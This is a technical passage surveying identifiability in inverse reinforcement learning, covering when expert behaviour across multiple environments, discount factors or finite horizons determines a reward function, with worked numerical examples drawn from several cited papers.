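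*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sharper example, with a good state of reward 1 and a bad state of reward 0. In one environment the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the other the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by $\beta$. The rank test succeeds for every positive $\beta$. But when $\beta$ is small, the expert's actions hardly matter, so both experts are almost optimal even for the negative of the true reward. An observer who accepts an almost perfect fit may infer that negated reward, and a policy trained on it performs badly in a new environment.

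### When the experts don't share a reward

The theorem assumes that both experts pursue the same reward, and the data can sometimes show that this is false. With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations and the rank is 35, so the two policies must satisfy 55 further conditions for a shared reward to exist. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives a rank test for any number of experts with different discount factors. Some reward reproduces all the policies if and only if appending the column of known terms to the matrix leaves its rank unchanged.

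The two-state world has four equations and rank 3, so one condition must hold for a single reward to fit both policies. Suppose the expert likes moving and earns 1 each time it changes state. "Switch" then earns 1 on average in environment 1 but only 0.5 in environment 2, where it often fails. The expert stays 27 percent of the time in environment 1 and 38 percent in environment 2. No reward that depends only on the state and the action fits both policies, because the average reward for switching differs between the environments even though the expert's taste is the same.

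The check can also fail to detect that the experts' rewards differ. Suppose that the expert in environment 1 earns 1 in state 1, as before, while the expert in environment 2 earns 2 there. The second expert stays in state 1 with probability 0.84. The equations now have a solution, but neither expert has that reward. Under it, staying earns the same in both states, leaving state 2 earns 9 more than staying, and leaving state 1 earns 9 less. Two experts who shared this reward would act exactly as these two do, so the observer cannot detect the error from their behavior. An expert with the original reward and half the temperature would act just like the second expert, so unequal temperatures can cause the same error.

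### Transitions, temperature and rare actions

The matrix $M$ consists entirely of transition probabilities and discount factors, so mistakes about them carry over to the inferred rewards. If the observer believes that "switch" succeeds 60 percent of the time in environment 2, when the true figure is 50 percent, the equations still have a solution. The observer then concludes that the expert prefers leaving state 1 to staying by 0.41, and prefers staying in state 2 to leaving by the same amount. In fact, the expert is indifferent in both states. The same error appears if the observer has the correct probability and the expert has the wrong one, because the equations describe how the expert plans.

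Discount factors raise the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* shows that if the observer assigns the wrong discount factors, the rewards that fit the experts' behavior may not include the true one. The paper's experiments suggest a partial remedy, because with enough experts, only a small set of discount factors allows any reward to fit. A poor fit can therefore reveal a wrong guess.

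The temperature does not appear in $M$, so the observer can run the rank test without knowing it. If both experts have the same unknown temperature and the rank test succeeds, the observer can identify the reward up to scale and shift.

If an expert never takes some action, the logarithm of its probability is minus infinity and the equation for that action disappears. For an optimal expert in the two-state world, the rank is still 3, but the second environment only gives the same inequality between the two rewards as the first. It is also not enough for the expert to take every action sometimes. Rolland and colleagues give the example of an epsilon-greedy expert, which takes its best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Its action frequencies are the same whether the best action is slightly better or far better than the others.

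The expert must also reach every state. Cao and colleagues assume that it can get from any state to any other, so a soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that without this assumption, in a single environment with a fixed starting distribution, the expert's behavior leaves the reward undetermined in states it never visits, in addition to the usual shaping. If a state goes unvisited in either environment, the two-expert system loses that state's rows, which may leave its rank too low.

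### Other ways of mixing actions

The entropy bonus treats all actions alike, but a person may favor some out of habit. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* by Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) instead penalizes departures from a default policy $\pi_0$, and proves that replacing $\pi_0$ with another policy $\pi_1$ leaves behavior unchanged if the reward rises by $\lambda \log(\pi_0(a|s)/\pi_1(a|s))$. An observer therefore can't tell habit from preference in one environment, and adding a second with the same habit doesn't help. The default appears in both formulas for the reward and cancels when we equate them, so the observer finds the right value functions but still mistakes the habit for reward. If there are two actions and the default is to stay 80 percent of the time, the observer overestimates the reward for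 staying, relative to the other action, by $1.39\lambda$.

Rolland and colleagues extend their result from entropy to any strongly convex penalty on the policy, meaning one that curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Like entropy, such a penalty makes the expert's best mixture of actions unique. In the reward formula, another known function of the observed policy replaces $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$, and the value terms don't change. Since $M$ depends only on the value terms, the rank test is the same.

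The inferred reward is not. Take a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2$, for which the new term is

$$\lambda\Big(\pi(a|s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b \pi(b|s)^2\Big).$$

If an expert stays 71 percent of the time and switches 29 percent at a temperature of 1, the total values of the two actions differ by 0.42 under one penalty and by 0.9 under entropy. The observer has to know which penalty the expert uses, and Rolland and colleagues leave open whether a wider choice of penalties describes real people better.

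The extension also needs every action to have positive probability, which entropy guarantees but other penalties may not. Under the squared penalty with two actions, the expert never takes the worse action if its total value is lower by $\lambda$ or more. The observer then learns only that the gap is at least $\lambda$, so an inequality replaces one of the equations used in the rank test.

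## Observing two discount factors in one environment

An observer often can't change how the world responds to actions, but can still find two experts who discount the future differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* gives the example of intensive care clinicians. Those who take patients off ventilators more aggressively prioritize immediate changes in the patient's state, so they act as if they had a lower discount factor than their colleagues. If the two experts share the transition probabilities and the reward, the general rank test reduces to a check on a matrix that is half as wide and doesn't contain the discount factors.

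### Deriving the criterion

Fix one action $a_0$ and compare it with another action $a$ in the same state. The value of the current state cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so for expert $i$

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi^i(a|s)}{\pi^i(a_0|s)} = r(s,a) - r(s,a_0) + \gamma_i \sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,V^i(s').$$

The difference in reward is the same for both experts. Subtracting expert 2's equation from expert 1's therefore removes it:

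$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi^1(a|s)\,\pi^2(a_0|s)}{\pi^1(a_0|s)\,\pi^2(a|s)} = \sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,u(s'), \qquad u = \gamma_1 V^1-\gamma_2 V^2.$$

The only unknown left is $u$, one number per state. Adding a constant to $u$ changes nothing, because the transition probabilities of both actions sum to one. The equations therefore determine $u$ up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} T_{a_1}-T_{a_0} \\ T_{a_2}-T_{a_0} \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} = |S|-1,$$

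with one block for each action other than $a_0$. Rolland and colleagues prove that two policies at different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this condition holds.

To get from $u$ to the reward, the observer equates the two experts' reward formulas for the action $a_0$, which gives

$$V^1(s)-V^2(s) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^2(a_0|s)}{\pi^1(a_0|s)} + \sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a_0)\,u(s').$$

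In each state the observer now knows both $V^1-V^2$ and $\gamma_1V^1-\gamma_2V^2$. Because the discount factors differ, these two equations determine $V^1$ and $V^2$ uniquely. The reward formula then gives the reward.

For the other direction, suppose the rank is lower. Then there is a non-constant function $u$ whose average over the next state, $h(s)$, is the same whatever the expert does in $s$. Add to the true reward the term

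$$u(s) - (\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,h(s) + \gamma_1\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,h(s').$$

This is shaping with the function $u-\gamma_2h$ for expert 1 and $u-\gamma_1h$ for expert 2, so neither policy changes. The term can't be constant, because then both shaping functions would be constant, and so would $h$ and $u$.

The criterion requires that, for every non-constant function of the next state, there is at least one state where the choice of action changes the function's average. Whether it holds does not depend on which two distinct discount factors are used, although nearly equal ones require far more data. Each state adds at most $|A|-1$ to the rank, so with 100 states and two actions, the choice of action must affect the next state in at least 99 of them.

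### The two-state world at 0.9 and 0.5

In the earlier two-state world, "stay" and "switch" always succeed. The two rows of $T_{\text{stay}}-T_{\text{switch}}$ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the rank is 1, as required. At a temperature of 1, the expert with discount factor 0.9 stays in state 1 with probability 0.711, and the expert with discount factor 0.5 stays with probability 0.622. Each expert is as likely to leave state 2 as to stay in state 1.

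Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the amounts by which each expert values state 1 above state 2. The logarithms of the odds of staying in state 1 are 0.9 and 0.5. Their difference gives

$$0.9\,g_1 - 0.5\,g_2 = 0.4.$$

We now apply the equation for $V^1-V^2$ to "stay", which keeps the expert in its current state, and subtract the equation for state 2 from the one for state 1. The policy terms contribute 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and the $u$ terms contribute 0.4, so $g_1-g_2=0$. The two value gaps are therefore equal, and by the first equation both are 1.

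For the patient expert, being in state 1 rather than state 2 at the next step is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 after discounting. That accounts for its whole preference for staying, so staying and leaving must earn the same immediate reward. By the reward formula, the reward for staying differs between the two states by 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. The impatient expert's behavior gives the same gap, 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

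Cao and colleagues (2021) ran a larger example with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards and transitions. They searched numerically for a reward that reproduced the exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, the search found rewards that fit the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true one. When they also required the reward to fit the policy at 0.25, the search consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from some numerical error.

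### When actions control too little

For example, a diner might choose lunch from a menu that changes from day to day in a way that doesn't depend on what they ordered. Each menu is a state, and the transition probabilities are the same for every action, so the stacked matrix is zero. The diner chooses each dish with probability proportional to $\exp(r(s,a)/\lambda)$ at any discount factor, so a more patient diner with the same rewards would order in the same way. An observer learns which dishes the diner prefers on each menu, but not which menus the diner likes to see.

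The criterion can also fail when actions do affect the future. When transitions are deterministic, we can check this without computing a rank. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if actions from some common state can lead to each of them, and they extend the links through chains. Each row of the stacked matrix then subtracts the indicator vector of one linked state from that of another, so the rank is $|S|$ minus the number of linked groups. The criterion holds when all states belong to one group.

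Suppose a courier starts at a depot and chooses between a short trip and a long one. The short trip consists of a final leg that returns to the depot, and the long trip adds an extra leg before it. The extra leg and the final leg are linked because the courier chooses between them at the depot. The depot is linked to neither, because the courier reaches it only from the final leg, where there is no choice. The rank is therefore 1 instead of 2.

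At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the extra reward from the proof is 1.45 for setting out on a short trip, 1 for setting out on a long one, 0.45 on the extra leg and −1.4 on the final leg. Counting the return to the depot, both trips gain 1 in total value for either courier, so no one can detect the addition by watching these two. A third courier who cared only about immediate reward would gain 1.45 from the short trip and 1 from the long one, so adding such an expert determines the reward in this case.

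In the 10-by-10 gridworld, Rolland and colleagues kept the noise fixed, changed only the discount factor, and recovered the reward up to a constant. The random part of a move cancels here too, so the linking argument applies to the intended moves. The result depends on the edges of the board. If the squares are colored like a chessboard, every move from an interior square leads to a square of the other color, so these moves never link squares of different colors. In a corner, though, a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, which links the corner to its neighbors. If the board wrapped around, the expert could not affect the color of its next square, and the rank would be 98 instead of 99.

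### One expert whose reward depends only on the state

The same matrix decides a question about a single expert. If the reward depends only on the state, then $r(s,a)-r(s,a_0)=0$, and the comparison of two actions becomes

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,V(s').$$

The state-only assumption removes the immediate reward, as subtraction did with two experts, and the remaining unknown, $V$, is multiplied by the same matrix as $u$ was. Cao and colleagues prove that if some state-only reward fits the policy, it is unique up to a constant exactly when only constant functions solve these equations with zeros on the left, which is the rank condition above. The discount factor must be positive, since an expert who ignores the future acts uniformly at random under any state-only reward.

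Under this assumption, the patient expert alone is enough to find the reward gap in the two-state world. Its log odds of 0.9 equal 0.9 times the value gap, so the value gap and the reward gap are both 1. But an expert with the rival reward $\log\pi$ has the same policy, so an observer who makes the same assumption about that expert gets the same answer, which is wrong.

Behavior can refute the assumption but can't confirm it. A state-only reward requires the log odds of staying in the two states to sum to zero. If the expert stayed in state 1 with probability 0.71 and in state 2 with probability 0.5, no such reward would fit. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which roughly means finding the reward that depends least on the action.

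Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine gave a similar result in a 2018 paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues object that the paper's condition doesn't state the role of the actions precisely and on some readings is not sufficient. For example, if the only action can lead from any state to any other at random, all the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behavior contains no information about the reward. In their corrected version, linking all the states is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if they are random and each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

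### States and actions on a continuous scale

Cao and colleagues also work out a case with real-valued states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise whose size may depend on both, and the reward is quadratic. A soft-optimal expert draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state. An observer sees three numbers: the slope and intercept of that mean, and the variance. The reward has five coefficients besides its constant, so observing one expert leaves two of them undetermined.

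Suppose an object's next position is its current position $s$ plus a push $a$ plus noise of fixed size. One expert's policy confines the reward's coefficients on $s^2$, $sa$ and $a^2$ to a line in three-dimensional space with direction $(\gamma-1,\ 2\gamma,\ \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That direction is $(-0.1,\ 1.8,\ 0.9)$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $(-0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ at $\gamma=0.5$. The two lines aren't parallel, so they meet in at most one point. A similar argument in the plane identifies the coefficients on $s$ and $a$.

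Cao and colleagues conclude that in this class of problems two different discount factors always determine the quadratic reward up to a constant. This requires the action to shift the average next state. If the action changed only the size of the noise, the position would be a non-constant function of the next state whose average did not depend on the action, so the coefficient on $s$ would remain undetermined.

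In the pushing example, a reward that depends only on position fits the policy if and only if the average push falls by one unit for each unit increase in position, so that the expert aims at the same spot from everywhere. Intuitively, an expert that is not penalized for large pushes has no reason to approach its preferred spot gradually.

### When the observer doesn't know the discount factors

All of this assumes that the observer knows each expert's discount factor. For human experts, this is as doubtful as assuming that the observer knows the temperature. A single policy gives no information about the discount factor, since the reward formula produces a reward that explains the policy for every discount factor from 0 up to 1.

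Two policies don't help much in the two-state world. For any two distinct discount factors that an observer might assign to the experts, exactly one reward up to a constant reproduces both policies. The observed probabilities are the same in every row of this table:

| Assumed discount factors | Value of state 1 minus state 2 | Reward in state 1 for staying minus leaving | Reward for staying in state 1 minus staying in state 2 |
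|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.72 and 0.4 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 2 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the observer mixes up which expert is patient and concludes that both prefer state 2.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* found the same thing in a toy problem. With two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried admitted exactly one reward up to a constant, and about 40 percent of those rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors admitted any reward, in a search over all combinations in steps of 0.01. This also held in the paper's two other test problems. The paper's explanation is that each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns.

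In the two-state world, the log odds of staying in state 1 equal the discount factor times the reward gap. Multiplying every expert's discount factor by 0.8 and the reward gap by 1.25 therefore changes no expert's behavior, however many experts there are. To identify the discount factors, the observer needs outside information, such as the discount factors of two of the experts. The observer can then calculate the other experts' discount factors from their log odds, because log odds are linear in the discount factor.

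Estimating patience and reward together is also harder computationally. A common method picks the reward that makes the observed actions most likely, giving later steps less weight. The paper proves that when the discount factors are also unknown, the combination with the best score may fail to reproduce the experts' policies. The score is a discounted sum of negative numbers, so assuming a lower discount factor can raise it even if the fit gets worse. The paper instead searches over discount factors in an outer loop and solves for the reward in an inner one. Its version for optimal experts recovered the order of the experts' patience but not the exact discount factors.

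### Experts without a constant discount factor

People may not have a constant discount factor to identify. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioral evidence that hyperbolic discounting models humans and other animals better than a constant factor does.

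Such an expert can change its mind without learning anything new. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. With $k=1$, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Discounting with a constant factor is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals.

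It is then no longer obvious what a good policy is, so Skalse and Abate define three. A resolute expert sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive expert joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three would act alike. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor and watches the naive expert would conclude that joining is worth at least as much as going home straight away, when joining lowers the reward by 1.

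Skalse and Abate prove their results for environments that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They show that the behavior of a noisy naive or sophisticated expert determines the reward up to one free number per state, as a soft-optimal expert's does, although no simple formula gives the other rewards that fit the behavior.

They then ask whether a reward learned from an expert with one way of discounting can predict behavior under another. Suppose the two ways give different weights to a reward one step away, and actions can change the chance of reaching at least one state other than the final one. Then for every reward there is another that produces the same policy under the first way of discounting and a different policy under the second. So a person's hyperbolic choices don't determine what a consistent planner with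 the same reward would do. The theorem also covers two constant discount factors, where it implies that a second expert can rule out rewards that fit the first. But it concerns one observed policy at a time and doesn't settle whether two hyperbolic experts with different values of $k$ would together determine the reward.

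## Finite horizons and conditions on the graph of states

A known end date can do the work of a second environment or a second expert. Suppose the expert makes exactly $T$ decisions, numbered 0 to $T-1$, and then receives a known final payoff $g(s)$ that depends on the state where it ends up and may be zero. Its policy now changes as time runs out, because later decisions have less future to affect. Write $\pi_t$ and $V_t$ for the policy and value function at decision $t$. Then

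$$\lambda \log \pi_t(a|s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s), \qquad V_T = g.$$

The reward $r$ has no subscript because it is the same at every step. At the last decision, only the known payoff remains after the immediate reward, so the expert's choice shows how the immediate rewards of the actions compare. Each earlier choice depends on the same rewards and on more future steps.

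An expert in the two-state world starts in state 1 and makes two decisions, with a discount factor of 0.5, a temperature of 1 and no final payoff. At the last decision it stays with probability 0.5 in either state, so staying and switching earn the same immediate reward. At the first decision it stays with probability 0.62, or log odds of 0.5. The immediate rewards can't explain this preference, so making the last decision in state 1 rather than state 2 must be worth 0.5 after discounting, or 1 before it. This recovers the true reward up to a constant from one expert in one environment.

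Most of this variation comes near the end. The gap between $V_t$ and the infinite-horizon value function is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ with each step back from the end. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the gap ten steps before the end is less than a thousandth of its size at the end, and the policy hardly changes from one step to the next.

### From path totals to rewards

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this variation is enough in environments with deterministic transitions. Their argument has two stages. First, multiply the equation for decision $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and add the equations along a path. Each value cancels against the next, as in shaping, which leaves

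$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \lambda \log \pi_t(a_t|s_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^T g(s_T) - V_0(s_0).$$

The observer knows the left side and the final payoff, and $V_0(s_0)$ is the same for every path from the same start. The policy therefore determines the total reward of every path up to one shared constant. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability, and prove it for any deterministic environment with a single starting state. (They leave the entropy bonus undiscounted, which only changes the weights on the left.)

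Strong identifiability means that the observer can also find the reward of each state-action pair up to a constant. Every path total is a weighted sum of those rewards, so the second stage is to solve a linear system. Without discounting, the weight on each pair is the number of times the path visits it. The observer can solve the system if and only if the matrix of visit counts, with one row per path and one column per pair, has rank $|S||A|$.

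This requires paths that differ enough, which Kim and colleagues express as a property of a graph. Each state-action pair is a vertex, and an edge leads from one pair to another if taking the first pair's action in its state can lead to the second pair's state. A vertex is $t$-covering if the expert can reach every vertex from it in exactly $t$ steps. The graph is coverable if some possible starting vertex is $t$-covering for some $t$. A graph is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles.

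When every vertex can be reached from every other, the graph is coverable if and only if it is aperiodic. With cycles of lengths 2 and 3, for example, the expert can spend any number of steps from 2 onward before departing, so it can time its arrival at whichever vertex it chooses for the same step. For such connected graphs, Kim and colleagues prove that a weakly identifiable environment is strongly identifiable at some horizon if and only if the graph is coverable. If the covering takes $T_0$ steps, a horizon of $2T_0$ steps after the first decision suffices. An algorithm from 1977 tests whether the graph is coverable by finding the greatest common divisor of the cycle lengths, in time proportional to the number of edges.

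### Two groups of states that alternate

In a periodic environment, the expert's behavior does not identify the reward at any horizon. For example, an environment could have two red states and two blue states. From either red state, "left" leads to blue 1 and "right" to blue 2. From either blue state, "left" leads to red 1 and "right" to red 2, so the colors alternate whatever the expert does.

Now add a number $c$ to the reward of both red states and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward of both blue ones. An expert who starts in a red state collects the extra amounts

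$$c - \gamma\frac{c}{\gamma} + \gamma^2 c - \gamma^3\frac{c}{\gamma} + \cdots = c - c + \gamma^2c - \gamma^2c + \cdots$$

The terms cancel in pairs. If the number of decisions is odd, one term is left over, but it is the same on every path. An expert who starts in a blue state also gets an extra total that depends only on the start and the number of decisions. The expert's choices never change, so an observer can't find $c$ by watching for longer or trying a different end date.

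With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $c = 3$, these two rewards produce the same behavior:

| State | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Red 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Blue 2 | 0 | −6 |

The observer can learn that red 1 is worth 1 more than red 2 and that blue 1 is worth 2 more than blue 2. But blue 1 is the best state under the true reward and worse than both red states under the altered one.

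Suppose the expert also has a third action in red 1, "wait", which keeps it in red 1. With two decisions left, an expert who waits collects $c$ and then $\gamma c$ in extra reward, a total of 4.5. One who moves to a blue state collects $c - c = 0$. At a temperature of 1, the altered reward therefore raises the log odds of waiting over moving by 4.5. With no final payoff, an expert with the true reward waits 35 percent of the time, and one with the altered reward waits 98 percent of the time. If the expert starts in red 1, three decisions are enough to identify the whole reward up to a constant.

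Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found the same effect in a 5-by-5 gridworld with random slips and a horizon of 15. The reward was identifiable from any starting cell until they removed all transitions from a cell to itself. Without those transitions, every move leads to a cell of the other chessboard color, so the colors alternate as red and blue did.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they move through a maze should use one that lets the mouse stay where it is.

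### Random transitions

Kim and colleagues also warn against applying the first stage to random transitions. In that setting, a path's probability doesn't always grow exponentially with its total reward, as the maximum-entropy formula assumes. For example, if the next state is uniformly random whatever the expert does, a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward acts at random and visits a state with a very high reward no more often than any other. The policy then doesn't determine the total reward of each path.

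Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to any known final payoff. They say that an environment has full access at horizon $T$ from a starting state if the expert can be in any state, with positive probability, when it makes its last decision. They prove that identification from a given start requires full access at some horizon. An observer learns nothing from a state the expert never reaches, and the periodic argument rules out starts from which the expert can be in only some of the states at any one time. The expert must also be able to return to the starting state, because otherwise every run collects that state's reward exactly once and adding a constant to the reward affects no decision. Similarly, when Shehab and colleagues started the agent inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter, the rewards in the strip remained undetermined.

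Full access is not sufficient. To see what else the observer needs, let $v = V_{T-1}$ be the value function at the last decision. Once the observer knows $v$, the equation for the last decision gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = v(s) + \lambda\log\pi_{T-1}(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,g(s').$$

Substituting this into the equation for an earlier decision gives, for every action $a$,

$$V_t(s) - v(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\big[V_{t+1}(s') - g(s')\big] - \lambda\big[\log\pi_t(a|s) - \log\pi_{T-1}(a|s)\big].$$

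The observer can apply this equation repeatedly from the first decision to the last, using any sequence of actions, whether or not the expert often chooses it. The result is

$$V_0(s_0) = \sum_s N(s)\,v(s) + G.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the expected number of decisions made in state $s$ under that sequence, with later decisions discounted, and $G$ collects terms that the observer knows. The left side is the same for all sequences, so comparing two sequences gives a linear equation for $v$.

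In the two-state world with two decisions, starting with "stay" gives $N = (1.5, 0)$, and starting with "switch" gives $N = (1, 0.5)$. The values of $G$ are, respectively, $\log(0.5/0.62) = -0.22$ and $\log(0.5/0.38) = 0.28$. Setting the two expressions equal gives $0.5\,v(1) - 0.5\,v(2) = 0.5$, so $v(1)$ exceeds $v(2)$ by 1, as before.

Cao and colleagues say that an environment has full action-rank if the lists $N$ for all action sequences, stacked as the rows of a matrix, have rank $|S|$. They prove in Theorem 4 that with full access and full action-rank at horizon $T$, the policy and the final payoff determine a time-independent reward up to a constant, if such a reward exists. With full access but without full action-rank, the reward remains undetermined.

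When transitions are random, the second half of the theorem can fail if the matrix covers only lists of actions fixed in advance. Suppose a building has a hall and two side rooms. From the hall, the next room is one of the three at random, whatever the expert does. In a side room, the expert can stay, cross to the other side room or return to the hall. If it starts in the hall and follows a fixed list of actions, it is always equally likely to be in either side room. The columns of the matrix for these two rooms are therefore identical, and the rank is at most 2. Yet an expert who is in a side room with two decisions left shows which room it prefers by staying, crossing or returning, so three decisions identify the reward up to a constant. The theorem is correct if the expert's next action may depend on the state it has reached, which Cao and colleagues allow in a footnote by treating a rule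 that assigns an action to every state as a single action.

### How long the horizon must be

For deterministic transitions and a positive discount factor, Cao and colleagues derive horizons that are always long enough. Let $d$ be the number of steps in the shortest route from the start to the farthest state.

- If the expert can stay in the starting state, $d+1$ decisions are enough. It can wait at the start and then leave for any state so as to arrive there for its last decision.
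- If there are two cycles through the starting state whose lengths $R$ and $R'$ have no common factor greater than 1, $d + RR'$ decisions are enough. The expert uses up the spare time by going around the two cycles in different combinations.
- If the expert can get from any state to any other and the graph is aperiodic, some finite horizon is enough.

The first bound gives two decisions for the two-state world. The bound by Kim and colleagues gives five, because covering the graph from the vertex "stay in state 1" takes two steps and their horizon excludes the first decision.

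The same bounds hold for random transitions if each state has as many linearly independent actions as it has possible next states, the condition Cao and colleagues set for state-only rewards. Combinations of actions can then reproduce the effect of moving to any particular next state with certainty.

The three-state example that Cao and colleagues use to illustrate the second bound has the same structure as the courier's route, where observing two discount factors was not enough. The short and long trips are cycles through the depot of lengths 2 and 3, and the final leg and the extra leg are each one step away, so $d + RR' = 1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$. Three possible schedules of seven decisions give the following visit counts, without discounting, for the depot, the final leg and the extra leg:

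$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 3, so the courier's reward is identified up to a constant.

Counting the schedules directly shows that five decisions are enough, rather than seven, and that four are enough if the discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1. With five, the observer can see the courier choose at the depot with one, two and three decisions left. With one left, the courier compares the immediate rewards of setting out on a short trip and on a long one. With two left, it also compares the rewards of the final leg and the extra leg, where it would make its last decision. With three left, a short trip brings the courier back to the depot for its last decision, while a long trip has it on the final leg at that point, so it also compares the depot with the final leg. Observing two couriers with different patience would not reveal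 this last comparison.

Checking full action-rank by listing all action sequences soon becomes impractical. The 5-by-5 gridworld with four actions and 15 decisions has $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, action sequences before the last decision. Shehab and colleagues avoid the list by treating the value of each state at each decision as a separate unknown. This gives at most 1,500 equations with 475 unknowns: 100 rewards and 375 values. The reward is identified if and only if every reward that solves the equations with the policy terms set to zero is constant. The test takes polynomial time and also works for random transitions.

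### When the reward changes with time

These results require the reward to be the same at every step. If it can change with time, an observer can choose any value function for each decision and compute rewards that fit. In a problem with 25 states and 50 decisions, that leaves 1,250 free parameters, compared with 25 for one policy in an infinite-horizon problem.

In the two-state world, an expert who gets an extra 0.5 for staying in state 1 at the first decision, but not at the second, acts exactly like the expert who wants to be in state 1 later. The change in behavior could therefore equally come from a change in taste, although the observer attributes it to foresight.

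Longer horizons can sometimes expose the error. If the expert makes three decisions and is indifferent at the last one, then under a fixed reward it must stay in state 1 equally often at the first two. No fixed reward fits if it stays 80 percent of the time at the first decision and 62 percent at the second. But if a fixed reward fits, so does a changing one, for example $r_t(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_t(a|s)$ when there is no final payoff.

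Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts from the last decision and works backward, extending the period that a single reward can explain as far as possible before it starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes. This criterion favors simple explanations, and an expert whose tastes drift slowly doesn't fit it.

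### The end date and the final payoff

If the observer doesn't know the final payoff, the end date provides no help with shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, add $\Phi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\Phi(s')$ to the reward and add $\Phi$ to the final payoff. Along every path, the extra total is on average

$$\Phi(s_0) - \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) = \Phi(s_0),$$

so the policy stays the same at every step. The observer is left with the same one free number per state as in an endless problem.

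For example, suppose an expert in the two-state world earns 0.5 for every action that leads to state 1 and loses 1 if it finishes there. At the last decision, the bonus of 0.5 and the discounted loss of 0.5 cancel, so the expert is indifferent. At the first decision, the bonus alone gives log odds of 0.5 for staying in state 1. An observer who assumes no final payoff concludes that this expert earns 1 per step in state 1.

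A wrong end date causes a similar error. Suppose the observer believes that the task ends one step earlier than it does. At what the observer takes to be the last decision, the expert still stays in state 1 with probability 0.62. The observer attributes this to the immediate reward and infers the rival reward $\log\pi$. The relevant end date is the one the expert plans for. A worker on a fixed-term contract knows the date but may expect a renewal, and a mouse in a maze may not know when the trial will end. If the mouse doesn't know, letting it stay still makes the graph aperiodic, but its behavior still doesn't change as the end approaches.

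### Learning a policy for every step

With an infinite horizon, an observer can estimate the policy from a single long run in which the expert keeps returning to every state. With a finite horizon, each step has its own policy and the observer sees only one choice per step in each run, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, the observer needs many runs. The decisions near the end matter most, and the observer must see enough of them in every state, including states the expert rarely occupies at that point.

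In 2025, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay ran gridworld experiments on a harder task, finding when a reward changes. The gridworld had 25 cells and 50 decisions, and the true reward changed five times. With the exact policy, or with estimates from 8 million runs, their algorithm found all five changes in each of ten trials. With 1 million runs it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 runs about one. The method accepts any reward within the margin of sampling error, so a smaller sample lets a reward with fewer changes fit.

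## What no number of environments reveals, and when prediction still works

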